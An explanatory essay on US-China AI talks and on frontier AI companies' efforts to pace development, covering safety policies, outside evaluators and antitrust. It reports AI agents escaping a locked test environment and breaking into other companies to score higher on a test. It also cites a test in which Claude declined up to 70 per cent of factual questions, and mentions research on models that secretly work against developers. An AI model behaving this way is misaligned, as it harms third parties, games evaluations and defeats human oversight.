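Before that could happen, the two governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that they would probably concentrate on events that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The consultant Paul Triolo points out that each government would first need a law requiring its companies to report serious incidents, because it cannot pass on a warning it never received. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that nobody had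 said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

The governments may also disagree about what such a channel is for. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. American officials tend to see a hotline as a precaution that both sides need most when relations are bad. Some Chinese analysts compare it to a seat belt that encourages a reckless driver to speed, and would rather the Americans stayed further away. A Chinese official who thinks like this may not answer during the kind of crisis for which the Americans wanted the hotline. To prevent that, each side would have to ask the other when it would refuse to answer, and why.

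### The meeting in Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described his aims for the next round, saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge. He also said that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. Abbe recommends a similar combination of dialogue and realism about differences.

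Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had done for no other foreign leader. Asked earlier about disagreements in his administration over chips, Trump had told reporters, according to HeadTopics, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". The Commerce Department issued its new chip rule the day he said this, and the rule took effect on the day of the meeting.

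Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against the safety risks of AI and for AI to remain "under human control". The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Xinhua's account mentions no session of the AI dialogue and no progress on the incident channel, and the White House had published no account by the following day. It is therefore unclear whether the November exchange that both governments had promised took place as a separate meeting or the leaders' conversation was meant to replace it. The new US-China Board of Trade did meet, by video on 13 November.

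On 20 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which was more than the Chinese had claimed. He called the agreement very important (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
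| The term "super intelligence" | Both sides agreed to use it | China respects the American wording |
| Human control, November 2026 | Humans must take part in any major military operation | AI must always remain under human control |

If Bessent is right, the promise goes well beyond the one made in Lima, because it also covers conventional weapons. But he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations. An autonomous drone that picks its own target would break a promise about the first, but perhaps not one about the second. The Chinese account does not mention military decisions. Each government could later accuse the other of breaking an agreement that the other does not think it made.

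Both leaders had reasons to keep relations friendly. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says that China needs to stop the escalation of export controls, and that Chinese officials see Trump as more accommodating than much of his administration. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University doubts that any summit will change the American decision to compete. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Even if that is true, Trump has two years left in office, and the Iran nuclear deal shows that an understanding between particular leaders may count for little after one of them leaves.

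Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, shortly before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

### Talks between scientists

Scientists from the two countries have been more specific than their governments. The best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two Canadian pioneers of modern AI, and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or deceive its makers about its abilities. In Venice that September, they called for research on how countries could verify one another's safety claims. A meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 focused on systems that might deceive people and escape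 their control.

An older dialogue, between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, started in 2019 and included former officials and retired officers. By 2020 its members had discussed keeping AI away from nuclear command systems, four years before Biden and Xi said anything similar in Lima. Participants also compiled a glossary of AI terms in English and Chinese. Given the confusion over *tongyong rengong zhineng* and "super intelligence", the glossary may be among the most useful results of U.S.-Chinese talks on AI.

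No documents yet link the scientists to Xi's remarks about human control, whereas documents do trace the idea of sealed seismic stations from a Pugwash meeting to Khrushchev's letter. The remarks may have other sources, since Chinese government principles already required AI to be "controllable" in 2019, and a party that values control over society has its own reasons to want control over machines. The scientists have shown that Chinese and American experts can describe the danger in the same terms, but the two governments may not give it the same weight.

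Contact between American and Chinese AI researchers is also getting harder. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers not to travel to the United States, fearing that they might reveal secrets or be detained by the Americans. With less contact, each government has to guess at more things it could have learned by asking.

### Understanding and interest

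Self-interest explains most of what the two governments have agreed on. Both wanted the 2025 truce because each could damage the other's industry, and both could accept human control of nuclear weapons because neither wanted the alternative. Neither agreement required either government to change its mind about the other's motives. Chip controls remain in place because the two governments understand that they want opposite things.

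Understanding has mattered more to how officials carried out these policies. Lutnick could have defended the same sales without offending the people he hoped would buy the chips, and the Chinese foreign ministry avoided a pointless quarrel over a name. Understanding could matter much more in the incident channel. Both governments want to avoid a war that starts with an accident, but a Chinese duty officer cannot judge from that shared interest alone whether to believe an American counterpart.

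A Chinese official would have better reason to believe an American call explaining an AI incident if earlier calls had disclosed things the Americans had reason to hide. Suppose that an American laboratory loses control of a system for two days, no Chinese computer is affected, and the press has not found out. Reporting it to China would embarrass an American company and reveal something about what its models can do. A government that meant to use the channel only for excuses would keep quiet. Each side would learn more about the other from a few such reports, in both directions, than from another summit.

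## AI companies and their governments

An AI company that loses control of a system has to think about its competitors as well as foreign governments. If it stops work to find out what went wrong, it may fall behind companies that keep going. How much it will give up for safety therefore depends partly on what it believes about its competitors.

### Pausing only with a lead

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has written beliefs about its competitors into its safety rules. In 2023 it promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptably low. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained this promise. It applied whatever other companies did, though Anthropic could always revise the policy.

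Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong precautions, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

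Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving highly capable models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has catastrophic risk under control, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level of capability can make such an argument, and its own precautions are worse than theirs.

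Anthropic does not promise to delay when rivals are close and it cannot tell how careful they are. That may well be the usual situation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Evidence about every competitor is also hard to get. If Anthropic had four close competitors and thought each was 80 per cent likely to be careful enough (an invented figure), the probability that all four were careful enough would be only 41 per cent, assuming their chances were independent.

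If every company adopted the same conditions for slowing down, each might continue while it waited for evidence about the others, even if all of them wanted to slow down. Rousseau's hunters lose the stag in a similar way. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and hopes that other developers will invest in showing how safe they are.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had become dangerous, because the declaration would have required very burdensome precautions or even a pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, nonetheless treats the abandoned commitments as a question of trust. A competitor could reasonably conclude that any AI company will drop its next safety promise once keeping it becomes burdensome.

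### Who is the less careful rival?

Anthropic builds AI even though it considers the technology dangerous. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, it calls this "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the field to less careful developers.

Its competitors have said similar things about one another. In 2015, months before they helped to found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk later fell out with OpenAI, and when he launched xAI in 2023, he said he would prefer to pause advanced AI but did not think that realistic. In April 2025 OpenAI warned that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Google DeepMind had already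 said that its precautions might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

These statements resemble Bronfenbrenner's mirror images, but they need not be mistaken. A company needs only one careless rival to make the argument, so every company except the least careful could be right. Anthropic could be convinced that OpenAI was careful and still make the argument because a third company close behind them seemed reckless.

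Anthropic also has some reason to expect rivals to take advantage of its restraint. Earlier in 2026 it refused to let the US armed forces use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* said OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand of their employees urged them to resist the pressure, so a company's staff may be more willing to show restraint than its executives.

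### Testing a rival's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both companies published their findings in August.

Anthropic reported that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as its own models or better overall. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with harmful requests more readily than Claude did. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more errors.

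Anthropic published evidence that some of OpenAI's models behaved at least as well as its own, though it had no commercial reason to do so. The tests covered only finished products, so they could not show how well OpenAI guarded its unreleased models or whether it would slow down if Anthropic did. Beliefs about that last question matter most in the AI game.

### A letter, an essay and a pledge

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

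Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-ins had forced the company to pause its model training. He did not wait for competitors to pause too, so companies do not always act out of fear of a less careful rival.

A week after the disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, were among the signatories. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research if that became necessary.

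One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, said the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic might each privately favour slowing down, but neither group could count on the other until both had said so in public. Still, they gave up little by signing, because they asked for the ability to slow down, not for an actual slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the aim in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

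Amodei went further in September, writing that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek wider agreement, including with China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

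Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit such evaluators too. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man had endorsed the whole plan. But according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned that Meta had already delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. On that view, each company can decide for itself when to slow down.

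### Did the concessions work as Osgood expected?

At first, events followed Osgood's plan for small, public concessions quite closely. Anthropic acted without waiting for an agreement, announced what it would do and risked little. Altman made his pledge on 12 September, the day the essay appeared.

OpenAI then delivered something smaller, signing agreements on 16 November with four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise, because OpenAI is giving each group only the access its particular assessment needs. A company that planned to cut corners would have more to fear from outsiders who could look wherever they liked, so by Kydd's reasoning the narrower offer is weaker evidence of good intentions.

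Anthropic later made a larger concession. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Anthropic had also barred any new model that advances the frontier from helping to build later models during its first 14 days, except in safety work.

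Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, and by his own figures it is. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest American rival, it could lose about half its lead. He estimates that Chinese models are usually at most six to 12 months behind, and six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that. The 14-day rule should set the company back less, since older models can presumably continue the research in the meantime.

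Osgood advised announcing such steps beforehand, but Amodei announced the delay only on the last day of November. By then, outsiders could no longer easily tell whether it was a sacrifice or a schedule that had slipped. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he described Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Competitors have had little time to respond, but Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

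The companies may also have moved together for reasons that had little to do with reassurance. OpenAI and Anthropic had both just lost control of AI agents, and employees of both had signed the July statement. Altman had already said that month that the world might have to pace AI development. The thaw of 1963 is similarly hard to interpret because it followed the missile crisis.

Amodei attributes imitation between companies to recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competitors copy Anthropic because they want to hire the same people, whatever they think of its motives. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may praise a practice merely to show that they would fit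 in at Anthropic, and that a company that stays in front to set an example also pushes everyone else to go faster.

### What outside evaluators can check

Evaluators have gained some independence since the summer. In June, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement. It disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication (METR, 2026).

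The November agreements are more detailed. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

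Outside assessment of AI companies still depends heavily on whether employees are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to outside assessment. It is also unsettled who should pay evaluators, who can hardly be independent if they depend on fees from the companies they assess.

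Even an evaluator with full access faces technical limits. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, said it is very difficult to learn from a test how a model will behave in other settings. Anka Reuel of Stanford University added that results are less reliable when researchers test several models acting together rather than one model.

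It would be easier to establish whether a company had begun a large training run, which is also what a rival would most need to know before agreeing to slow down. But OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and METR are about whether its models are safe, and do not commit either group to monitoring how fast the company is moving. An evaluator that worked inside two competing companies could tell each whether the other was keeping to a limit without revealing how the other's models worked, but both companies would have to trust it with their secrets.

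### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Governments that want to limit an arms race can sign a treaty, but American companies that agreed to delay their products might be breaking competition law, which generally forbids competitors to restrict output by agreement. Felstead argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of this law can deter companies even from testing models together or sharing information about dangers. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, he warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that the law might prevent it.

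A concern for safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that competitors could not justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

The law could also hinder Osgood's method. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, for inviting collusion. Its chief executive had described on a call with investors the terms on which the company would end a price war. If Amodei said publicly that Anthropic would delay its next model for three months provided OpenAI did the same, he would be inviting reciprocation as Osgood recommended, and a regulator might object. An unconditional delay is legally safer,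 but it gives rivals less reason to respond.

The government could remove much of this risk. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge an arrangement, and Congress can exempt one. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need such support. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a body that would test advanced models before release. Common testing standards are probably easier to defend in court than an agreement to stop training.

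Investors also constrain AI companies, in a way that governments do not face in the same form. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei should not set the pace for an industry in which his own company is winning and preparing to sell shares. Anthropic has since gone public. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on news of the November essay. One morning's trading proves little, but the delay evidently did not frighten investors. They may have admired Anthropic's caution or expected the rules Amodei proposed to hold back its competitors.

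### What companies and the government want

Under a binding law, AI companies would not have to trust each other, because all would face the same delay. In June Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments, and Axios noted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that this went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. In November he proposed a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before new models could help build their successors, while Anthropic's self-imposed wait is 14 days. A company in an assurance game would behave this way, accepting a small handicap alone and a larger one if its rivals shared it, but so would a company that expected the law to hurt its rivals more.

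Donald Trump refused to slow AI down. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September he presented a voluntary accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company). The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

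| Who | What they say they want |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A law that binds all leading developers, and continued limits on chip sales to China |
| OpenAI | Work led by the US government on tools for slowing AI, in case the world needs them |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | An American-led standards body to test advanced models |
| Mark Zuckerberg | No industry-wide slowdown |
| Donald Trump | American victory in AI, with companies policing themselves |
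| Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders | A permanent ban on superintelligent AI |

Voluntary promises have a mixed record. In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the White House about testing their models and sharing information on risks. A year later MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) found more attempts to expose flaws in models, but no meaningful transparency or accountability. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who reviewed the companies' replies, could not tell whether they would have taken the same steps anyway. OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the 2026 accord, which is at least one visible result, but Altman had promised more than that before the accord existed.

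Some of the opposition to Amodei comes from misreading him. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and he expects it to preserve the American lead. If Trump took the proposal as an offer to give up that lead, he misunderstood it. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI and exclude China from international governance. It was right that Amodei wants to keep export controls, but he also proposed coordinating with China on safety.

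A similar confusion surrounds open models, which anyone can download and modify. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* lists restrictions on them as the first part of Amodei's plan and treats his warnings as a way to crush competition. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic replied in the summer that it had never advocated banning such models. The conflict remains, however, because a developer cannot recall an open model once people have copied it, so a strict safety test before release could keep some of these models off the market without a formal ban.

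Other disagreements would remain even if each side understood the other perfectly. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude in ways Anthropic was unwilling to permit, and both sides knew it. Casar and Sanders want to outlaw systems that Amodei hopes to build safely. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan for controlling AI includes no plan for controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also expects big companies to write the rules. Amodei would apply the rules only to leading developers, but a small company that hopes to become one still has reason to worry.

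Amodei and Trump also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that escaped from OpenAI could take over the entire internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears about AI. In the AI game, they would put very different values on L, the loss from a catastrophe, and Trump could understand Amodei's motives perfectly and still not change his estimate. Evidence might change it, but the companies hold most of the evidence, and an official who suspects them of wanting to shut out competitors will discount what they say. Independent evaluators could therefore be as useful to the government as to rival companies.
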